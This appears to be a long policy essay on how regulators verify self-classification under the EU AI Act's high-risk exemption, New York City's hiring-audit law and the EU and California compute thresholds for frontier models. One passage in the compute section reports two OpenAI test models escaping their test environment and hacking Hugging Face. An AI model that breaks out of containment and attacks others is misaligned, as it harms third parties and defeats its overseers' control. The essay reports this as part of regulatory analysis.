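According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 80*, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is really high-risk must evaluate its classification. If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to make the system comply with the Act, and it may set a deadline. The provider must correct every copy it has made available in the EU. If people use the system in other countries, the authority must tell the Commission and the other Member States what it found.

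The authority can restrict the product or take it off the market if the provider doesn't take adequate corrective action in time. Article 80 provides for a fine if the provider fails to comply by the deadline, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it by the deadline does not face a fine under this article.

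That is fair to a small company that misread a hard rule, but it also lets a company with a weak argument claim the exemption, sell its product and pay for compliance only if somebody objects. To fine a company for the original decision, the authority must show why the company classified the system as it did. A plausible written assessment will make that harder, unless the company's emails reveal a different reason. Whether the threat of a fine deters anyone will also depend on how often authorities check.

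Article 80 allows "appropriate checks" that draw on the register, but it sets no minimum number. An authority can request any exempt provider's assessment, so it could choose 100 entries at random and read their assessments without first suspecting anyone. This audit would be inexpensive, but it would miss providers who never registered. Officials would have to look for those elsewhere, for instance in advertisements, at trade fairs and in complaints.

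Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can notice a pattern more easily than rejected job applicants can. Under the 2026 amendments, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority for a provider's documents, and the authority must obtain them from the provider if necessary.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, checks some systems. If a company that develops a general-purpose model also builds a hiring tool on it, the AI Office alone supervises that tool. The office can inspect the company's premises, question its staff, order access to the system and appoint outside auditors. A national authority that suspects such a company has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and may wait up to four months to hear whether the office will act. The office's powers are much stronger than those an IRB has over a researcher's description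 of a study, though so far they exist mainly in law rather than in practice.

### Advertising, small print and chains of agents

Article 80 requires authorities to apply the Commission's guidelines as well as the four conditions. That gives the guidelines unusual weight for a document the Commission itself describes as not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. According to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, the guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May.

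The Commission had apparently not published the final guidelines on classification by late November. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded both report that it planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, after a consultation that ran until 23 July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, reports that fortnight's developments, including the Commission's draft template for a different assessment under the Act, but does not mention final guidelines on classification.

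In the draft, classification depends on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. This makes checking easier, because an official can read much of the evidence on the provider's website without opening the software, and a company can't easily hide from the regulator what it tells its customers.

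Providers can't avoid the high-risk classification just by prohibiting a use in their terms of service. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant and forbids customers to use it for recruitment, but its website shows a manager using it to shortlist candidates. The Commission would disregard the ban and treat the assistant as high-risk. If a provider advertised a product as suitable for nearly everything and did not consistently exclude the listed uses, the Commission would also treat that product as high-risk, particularly where those uses are feasible and easy to foresee.

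Read literally, that would make many general assistants high-risk unless their makers excluded the listed uses in every document they publish. I expect most makers to write those exclusions carefully and remove the listed uses from their advertising. Employers will still paste CVs into the assistants. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then have to classify a system it did not build, and it may not know about Annex III.

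The employer may not get much help from the original provider either. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to give a new provider documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That exclusion can therefore keep the original provider outside the high-risk rules and also free it from helping a customer who becomes subject to them.

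The Commission also treats the parts of a combined system, including AI agents that pass work to one another, as a single high-risk system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person in a listed use. This applies even if some of the parts would qualify for the exemption alone. In a hiring product, for example, one agent might extract facts from CVs, another compare them with the job description and a third put the names in order. The Commission would assess the final ranking of applicants, even if the provider called the first and third agents procedural. An agent that only books interview rooms could stay exempt if it is separable and does not feed the ranking.

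This closes a loophole, at least where one company designs the whole chain. It is harder to apply when an employer connects agents from three suppliers, each of which has honestly assessed its own part, because only the employer can see the combined purpose.

### How often is the answer unclear?

Early evidence suggested that providers would struggle to classify their own systems. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, published its classification of 106 AI systems used in business. The institute judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent not to be, but could not classify the remaining 40 per cent, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

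The institute worked from the proposed law, before negotiators had agreed on the four conditions, and didn't have the Commission's examples. Some of the cases it found unclear would now be easy to classify. Others may have become harder, because a provider must now decide whether a use is listed, whether a condition applies and whether the system profiles anyone, and could get any of these wrong. Also, the companies that supplied the systems were not a random sample of European business.

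The study also measured how often one team was unsure, not how often two teams disagreed, and teams can disagree even when both are confident. The 40 per cent figure suggests that the trigger's wording may be unclear, but it can't be converted into an error rate for providers.

A direct test would give the same product files to providers, lawyers and officials from several countries, with and without the guidelines. The Commission says that a classification has uniform effect throughout the EU, but authorities in 27 countries will apply phrases such as "materially influence". If a Danish and a Greek official disagree on a fifth of the files, a provider that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. The test would cost little, and there is still a year to run it before the duties apply.

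### Applying the test to the job-application tool

The 40-person company from the earlier example sells software that ranks job applications. Annex III lists both analysing applications and evaluating candidates, so the company must meet one of the four conditions to declare its software not high-risk. It chooses (d), which covers preparatory tasks.

Under the Commission's draft, ranking applicants does not count as preparatory, because preparatory output must be general supporting information and a ranking evaluates each applicant. A tool counts as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably" influences the selection, for example by putting some applicants ahead of others.

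The rule against exempting systems that profile people leads to the same answer more directly. The tool processes applicants' personal data to judge how well they suit a job, so it evaluates a personal aspect of each applicant. An official can rely on this rule without arguing about what "preparatory" means. The company will struggle to claim honestly in its assessment that the tool does no profiling, since it would have to explain why scoring people's CVs does not evaluate the people.

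Suppose the company claims the exemption anyway and describes the tool in the register as one that "organises job applications for recruiters". The entry names condition (d) and looks much like an entry for a harmless CV database. Under the original rules the company would also have had to summarise its grounds, and a phrase such as "recruiters still see every applicant, in order of match" would have shown that the tool ranks applicants. Now an official has to request the assessment or visit the company's website to find that out. The website may be quicker, because a company that sells ranking software has good reason to advertise the ranking.

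The company could instead redesign the product as the searchable database that the Commission would exempt, but it would still have to decide how to order the results. If a recruiter searches for Java programmers and gets 300 names in alphabetical order, the software has not evaluated anyone. If it lists them by relevance, it begins to look like the ranking tool again, and the Commission's example of an exempt database does not specify how the results should appear.

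Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that went on sale before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the company launches in 2026 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can keep selling the ranking tool to private employers without meeting those duties. A company that releases updates every month will probably lose this exemption before long, but it will be the first to judge whether an update is significant.

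## What happened when New York City let employers decide whether its hiring law applied?

The EU's rules for hiring software do not apply until December 2027, but New York City began enforcing its own in July 2023. Employers there that use certain automated hiring tools must commission a bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Each employer decides for itself whether it uses such a tool. If it decides it doesn't, the law does not require it to register anything or write down its reasons.

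### What an employer has to do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to any "automated employment decision tool", which is, roughly, software that uses statistics or machine learning to give people a score, category, ranking or recommendation. Before an employer uses one to screen people for a job or promotion in the city, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

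The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence, but not proof, of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

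The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, can seek up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. Employers don't have to send DCWP their audits, and the agency keeps no public register of them.

### How the city narrowed the test

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP's final rule, adopted in April 2023, limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies "solely" on the tool's output; uses the output as one of several criteria, where it is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set"; or uses the output "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

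The first draft of the rule, in September 2022, used the words "overrule or modify", and DCWP dropped "or modify" that December. Recruiters probably adjust a decision slightly because of a score far more often than they reverse it. Suppose a recruiter likes a candidate, sees a low score and moves her from the top of the pile to the middle. The draft would have covered the tool, but under the final rule the employer can argue that the score didn't overrule the recruiter.

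The rule on weighting also leaves room for argument. Suppose an employer gives the tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 40 per cent and references 20 per cent. The law does not cover the tool, because the score does not outweigh every other criterion. If the score counted for 41 per cent and the interview for 39, the law would apply. Few recruiters probably use such exact percentages, so an employer may have to specify its weights for the first time when it asks whether it needs an audit.

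The 40-person company's ranking tool would be high-risk for all its EU customers under the European Commission's draft. In New York, whether the law applied would depend on how each customer used the tool. An employer needs an audit if it simply interviews the top 20 names, but not if its recruiters read every application and treat the ranking as background. The company that built the tool can't determine for its customers whether they need an audit, and applicants can't see what the recruiters do.

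Critics predicted this. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule. Civil society commenters, including some of the paper's own authors, often wanted to remove "substantially assist" because employers could use it to declare themselves outside the law. Industry commenters wanted to keep it. The phrase is in the law itself, so DCWP could hardly have deleted it, but could have interpreted it more broadly.

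### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed, which brought the total to 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

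Even these low numbers may overstate how often employers published audits. The researchers built their list of 511 employers mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, but they added employers from a pilot search that had already found audits from 14 employers. They then drew 391 of the 511 at random, so the sample probably included about 11 of those 14. More than half of the 18 reports may therefore have come from employers that were on the list because they had published audits. On the other hand, the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

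The documents were also hard to find. In searches that turned up no audit report, students clicked through an average of 19 pages. Fleischer-Black, in the trade-press report *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies' results in the law's first weeks, even with help from lawyers and auditors.

An employer that has posted nothing has not necessarily broken the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences.

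| Why a search finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool and the law covers it |
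| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term describes what the public knows about an employer, not a middle state between obeying the law and breaking it. Researchers can count the employers that have visibly complied, but they don't know how many employers the law covers, so they can't calculate what share that is.

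### How employers reached their answer

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied an audit. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs in order to comply.

Some employers seem to have misread the rule. Several told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That does not exempt an employer, because a tool that outweighs every other criterion also needs an audit. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

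Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, mostly auditors. One auditor described the "first hurdle" as clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. Others complained that the scope was too open to interpretation. Auditors have a commercial reason to want a broader law, so their opinion of the definition deserves somewhat less weight. But according to Wright and colleagues, several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, which a narrow definition can't explain.

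Fear of lawsuits might explain why some employers don't publish their audits. An employer that publishes an impact ratio below 0.8 gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence to use against it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. It may have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer when the researchers asked.

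### What the published audits revealed

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the published audits. The team, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

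In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is closer than it seems to the result in Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, where only nine of 386 ratios (2.3 per cent) were that low. Those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3 per cent of ratios are low and they are spread at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio.

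Many of the ratios are unreliable anyway, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change a group's selection rate. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* other applicants gave no demographic information. If all *x* belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

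For example, if a tool selects half the men and 45 of 100 women, the reported ratio for women is 0.9. If 50 further applicants did not give their sex and all were women, the true ratio could be from 0.6 to about 1.27. On this assumption, 70 per cent of the true ratios could have been below 0.8. The team accepts that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

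Other audits used little data from real hiring. The rule lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little of its own, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The organisations behind the other 12 may have ignored the yearly deadline, stopped using the tool or decided that the law no longer applied to them. Some may have been vendors, which were never required to publish.

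Publication let outsiders find these faults, but they could not do the same for employers that posted nothing. As a result, nearly all the criticism has gone to the employers that accepted that the law applied to them.

### The city's check and the state's

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

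The fullest account of how they did so is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published on the blog of DCI Consulting, a firm that performs these bias audits. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it or consult the city's technology office. More careful reading probably explains much of the gap, although DCWP has not confirmed the 17, and one company could account for several.

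DCWP had taken the 32 names from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had made of companies with published audits, so all 32 had already acted as if the law applied. The difference between one and 17 shows how badly DCWP checked published audits, but it does not measure how many employers wrongly decided that they didn't need one. The Comptroller's staff looked beyond the list, searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for vendors and employers that the law might cover.

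Otherwise, DCWP relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The test was small, with 12 calls according to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026). The same post reports that DCWP received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Even if 311 had passed on every complaint, that number might not have been much higher, since applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them.

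Wright and colleagues say that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The law's text partly supports both views. It lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation without waiting for a complaint, but it does not expressly entitle DCWP to demand an employer's records.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, technical help with reviewing audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread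 non-compliance, though an agency that waits for complaints would be unlikely to see such evidence even if it existed.

DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, ten months into his tenure, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under him and notes that the agency has more money and staff. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. With more resources, DCWP could start looking for silent employers, which it has refused to do, but a general promise of tougher enforcement doesn't commit it to that.

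### The city's own agencies

New York also relies on its own agencies to report what AI they use. In 2023, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli found that agencies such as the police and the education department had "ad hoc and incomplete" approaches to governing AI (City & State, 2023). Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) covers his office's follow-up, which found that by April 2026 the city had made progress, including a steering committee and an early risk-assessment process, but had only partly carried out the recommendations. The city still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools because it depended on agencies to declare them, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

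City agencies don't fear losing sales, and the mayor can order them to answer. If their self-reports still leave gaps, fear of lawsuits and lost business can't fully explain missing cases. Some officials may not recognise a tool as AI, or may not think of reporting it. The city's technology office points out that its March 2026 report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean better reporting, wider use of AI or both.

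The city was due to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. By late summer, City Hall had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

### Were most of the silent employers outside the law?

Employers that decided the law did not apply to them may have been right. The final rule is narrow, and DCWP's guidance excludes software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. More than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report that Gerchick and colleagues cite, but much of that software may only store and sort applications. Many employers probably let recruiters' judgement count for more than a score. Some may even have reduced their reliance on tools because of the law, an effect that a count of audits could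 not detect.

The students' figures are compatible with very different rates of compliance. If one in ten of the 267 employers with New York jobs used a covered tool, about 27 should have published an audit, and the 14 that did were roughly half of them. If half of the 267 used one, about 134 should have published an audit, and only around one in ten did. Some clients paid for audits and then withheld them, so some failures to publish were probably unlawful, but this isn't enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth.

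If most silent employers classified themselves correctly, few cases were missed, and the weakness is in the trigger itself. The law then leaves most applicants without an audit even when software ranks them, because their employers say they give the ranking less weight than the trigger requires. Better inspection would not help those applicants. If many employers misclassified themselves, DCWP could find some of them by asking a random sample of silent employers which tools they use and how.

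Requiring employers to register their claim that the law doesn't apply, as the EU requires for exempt systems, would at least distinguish employers that had considered the question from those that had not. Wright and colleagues go further and would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use. An outsider could then usually tell from the product whether the law applied. Some employers whose recruiters barely glance at the score would be audited needlessly, and employers could no longer avoid the audit by relying on the tool less.

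## Can anyone outside a developer tell whether a model crossed a compute threshold?

New York's law on hiring tools can apply or not depending on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which is hard to define and harder to observe. For the most powerful general AI models, the EU and California instead attach duties when training took more than a set number of operations (additions and multiplications). The EU's number is 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The developer keeps the records, so everyone else has to estimate the total.

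### Why lawmakers count operations

Most of the operations have traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a vast collection. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use before it starts. A regulator can therefore ask for notice while the model is still in training, which it couldn't do if the trigger were based on what the finished model can do.

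Lawmakers also expected more computation to produce more capable models, and the most capable models to be the most dangerous. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California put the same threshold into a state law that September.

### What the EU and California require

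The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This rule is separate from the Act's list of high-risk uses.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notice, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider's duties still apply. The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has reported, including one below the threshold, using other criteria such as how many businesses use it. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal alert if it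 suspects that a model meets the conditions.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As with the register of exempt systems, a provider that thinks the rule doesn't cover its model sends no notice, so the model is listed only if someone else raises the matter.

California's SB 53 has two tests. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" is a company with gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most duties apply only if a developer meets both tests. According to a California Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, while one that meets both must also publish and follow a safety framework.

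| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Does the company's size matter? | Not for the presumption | Yes, for most duties |
| Must the developer tell the government that it crossed the line? | Yes, within two weeks | No separate notice |
| Can officials cover a model below the line? | Yes, by designating it | No, the Legislature would have to change the law |

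In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded California's compute threshold. The analysts had to estimate training compute themselves because the law doesn't require developers to publish it.

A model above the compute threshold can still cause an incident that the state never officially hears about. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which is separate from the compute threshold. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI then asked for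 the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. If California agreed, a developer would need to know a model's running compute total during training, not only at release.

### Estimating compute from the model

An outsider can estimate training compute by working out how much arithmetic the model needed. A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer multiplies and adds once for every parameter to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. The usual approximation is therefore

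compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the compute formula needs the number in use, not the total. A developer that keeps its designs secret publishes neither figure, and it may not reveal how much text it used for training either. Outsiders guess the model's size from how fast it answers or what the company charges, and they guess the amount of text from what other developers have done. The errors multiply, so someone who overestimates both parameters and tokens by 73 per cent, a plausible mistake when the design is secret, gets about three times the true compute.

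### Estimating it from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

Suppose the developer trained the same model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or one another, so assume the developer used 40 per cent of their capacity. Together they would complete 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. At that rate, 2.4 × 10^25 operations would take six million seconds, or about 69 days.

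The developer can read the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the share of capacity used from its own systems. An outsider might learn the number of chips from a press release and the length of the run from rumors, but has to assume the share of capacity used. The speed is also uncertain because it depends on the precision of the numbers the chips handle. Halving the precision usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second, so an outsider who assumes the wrong format can get the total compute wrong by a factor of two even if the other three numbers are right.

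If an outsider's figure could be three times too high or too low, an estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 means the true total is between 8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^25. The model might therefore fall outside the EU presumption, but it is below California's threshold of 10^26 across the whole range. An error of that size leaves the answer in doubt only if the estimate is between a third of the threshold and three times it. Models near the frontier tend to be in that range.

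The Commission expects much more accuracy from the provider. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models let a provider choose its own method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. With that margin, the provider of the example model would estimate its total at between about 1.7 and 3.1 × 10^25 and would have no excuse for not notifying the Commission.

Someone with access to the records can also check one method against the other. The 10,000 chips could have done at most 6 × 10^25 operations in 69 days. If the developer reported a total of 8 × 10^24, it would be claiming to have used only 13 per cent of its chips' capacity. That could be true, since equipment breaks and engineers abandon runs, but an auditor would want the developer to account for the rest.

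### What goes into the total

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. California counts the compute used for both toward its compute threshold. The EU's AI Act counts compute used for activities that improve a model's abilities before release, and its recitals mention fine-tuning and synthetic data, which is training material written by another model.

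Compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data is harder for outsiders to estimate than pretraining compute. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of attempts that outsiders never see, and the developer may train on only some of them. Synthetic data leaves few traces in the finished product. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters that wrote five trillion tokens would use about 2 × 10^24 operations. If a new model took 8.5 × 10^24 operations to pretrain, that synthetic data would bring its total to 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, but an outsider who knew only the exact pretraining figure would place it below.

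A developer could try to stay under a threshold by splitting the work. Stopping at 9 × 10^24 operations, releasing the model and then resuming its training shouldn't help, because both laws add later stages by the same developer to the earlier ones. The outcome is less clear when one company builds on another's model, since the second company may not know how much computation the first one used. A developer could also train ten specialist models with 5 × 10^24 operations each and sell them as one assistant that passes each question to the most suitable specialist. The customer would see one product, and training its parts would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations in total, although no single model came near the threshold.

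Distillation raises a similar problem. A small model learns from the answers of a large one and picks up much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose training the large model took 3 × 10^25 operations, generating its answers took another 10^24, and training the small model took 2 × 10^24. The small model's total is 3 × 10^24 if it includes only its own training and generating the answers, but 3.3 × 10^25 if it also includes the large model's training. The phrase "synthetic data generation" in the Act's recitals fits the first reading better, and a provider would certainly prefer the lower total.

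When a model is close to a compute threshold, even honest engineers could reach different totals and disagree about whether it crossed, especially if they differ on how to count experiments on smaller models or a supplier's work.

### Anthropic's figures surprised outside analysts

Outsiders can rarely compare their estimates of training compute with a developer's own figure. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed one in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform*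 (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

One of the commenters there, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 family of models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov worked out which assumptions might have been wrong.

| Assumption about Claude Opus 4 | Before the disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
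| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total from the formula above | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Above California's line? | Yes | No |

Nesov's revised estimate assumes a model about 30 per cent smaller, trained on half as much text per parameter. Neither change is large, but together they cut the estimated training compute by a factor of four, because a smaller model also needs less text at any given ratio of text to parameters. The second estimate may be no better than the first, since it started from the answer Anthropic had just given. But the revision shows how a knowledgeable person, reasoning carefully from prices and hardware, can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

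Outsiders thought Claude models were covered by the law, but most of this year's apparently weren't. Regulators usually worry about the opposite error, missing a model that is covered. An official who relied on public estimates would have spent time asking Anthropic about models outside the law, and anyone who used those estimates to count the frontier models in California probably counted too many.

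But the disclosure also reveals a problem that better estimates can't fix. Some of Anthropic's most advanced models of 2026 fall below California's compute threshold even when the developer counts honestly. SB 53 doesn't treat them as frontier models, so the duties attached to releasing a frontier model don't apply to them. A company with no model above the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models were.

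Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models and doesn't name them. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, in which case Anthropic is still a frontier developer with duties for those models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, so a model that used considerably less than 10^26 operations could still exceed it.

### Could cloud companies report their customers?

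Many developers rent their chips, so the company that owns the data centre also has records of the work. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required suppliers of computing power to identify any customer who rented enough to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to do so. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts that bill, which would have bound developers, auditors and computing suppliers, with the later SB 53, which puts duties only on developers.

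A cloud company knows how many chips a customer reserved and for how long. For the example model, its records would show about 16.7 million chip-hours, enough for 6 × 10^25 operations at full capacity. The company could therefore be confident that the run stayed below California's line. The run would exceed the EU's line if the customer used more than about 17 per cent of the chips' capacity for training, which is likely if the customer did nothing else with them. But a developer can also use the same chips to answer its users' questions, and the bill is the same either way.

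A customer could also split the run among cloud companies. If it rented equal shares from three, each would supply 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below 10^25. A reporting rule would therefore need a much lower trigger than the law's threshold, and some authority would have to match the reports by customer. Training one model across distant data centres is technically awkward, but a developer can easily use one supplier for pretraining and another for reinforcement learning.

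The largest developers can avoid outside suppliers. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so a reporting rule for cloud companies would make Google report on itself. Smaller developers that rent all their computing power would be the easiest to check, although they are less likely to cross the threshold.

Another objection is privacy, since these records can reveal a customer's research plans to the government. A cloud company may also compete with its customers in AI, and neither side would welcome a requirement that the company look closely at what its customers' programs are doing. It would be less intrusive for cloud companies to report only chip-hours and dates, and the government could still notice if a company had rented 17 million chip-hours without filing anything.

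### Chips and electricity

Sales records and power supplies can be used to estimate the most computation a developer could have done. A company with 500 of the example chips, running at 40 per cent of capacity all year, would complete about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, too few to cross even the EU's threshold in that time unless it rented more chips. An authority with reliable data on who owns chips could rule out such companies without asking them anything.

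The method fails for large companies. With 100,000 of the same chips, a developer could finish the example run in a week, and in a year it could do enough arithmetic for more than 100 models at the EU's threshold or 12 at California's. Everyone already knows such a company could have crossed a threshold, but outsiders can't tell from its chip count which of its models did.

Evidence from electricity use has the same limits. If each chip, including its share of servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, then 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts. Grid applications, planning documents and satellite pictures can show that someone has built a site of that size. They can't show whether it was used to train one large model, train 20 small ones or serve customers. A 69-day training run on a dedicated site might stand out, but a week-long run at a site ten times larger probably wouldn't.

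Developers could publish some of the missing information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power between activities. If outsiders knew what chips a developer had and what share of its computing power went to training, they could narrow their estimates a good deal. They would still have to divide that share among individual models and trust that the developer had classified its work correctly.

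### What insiders can report

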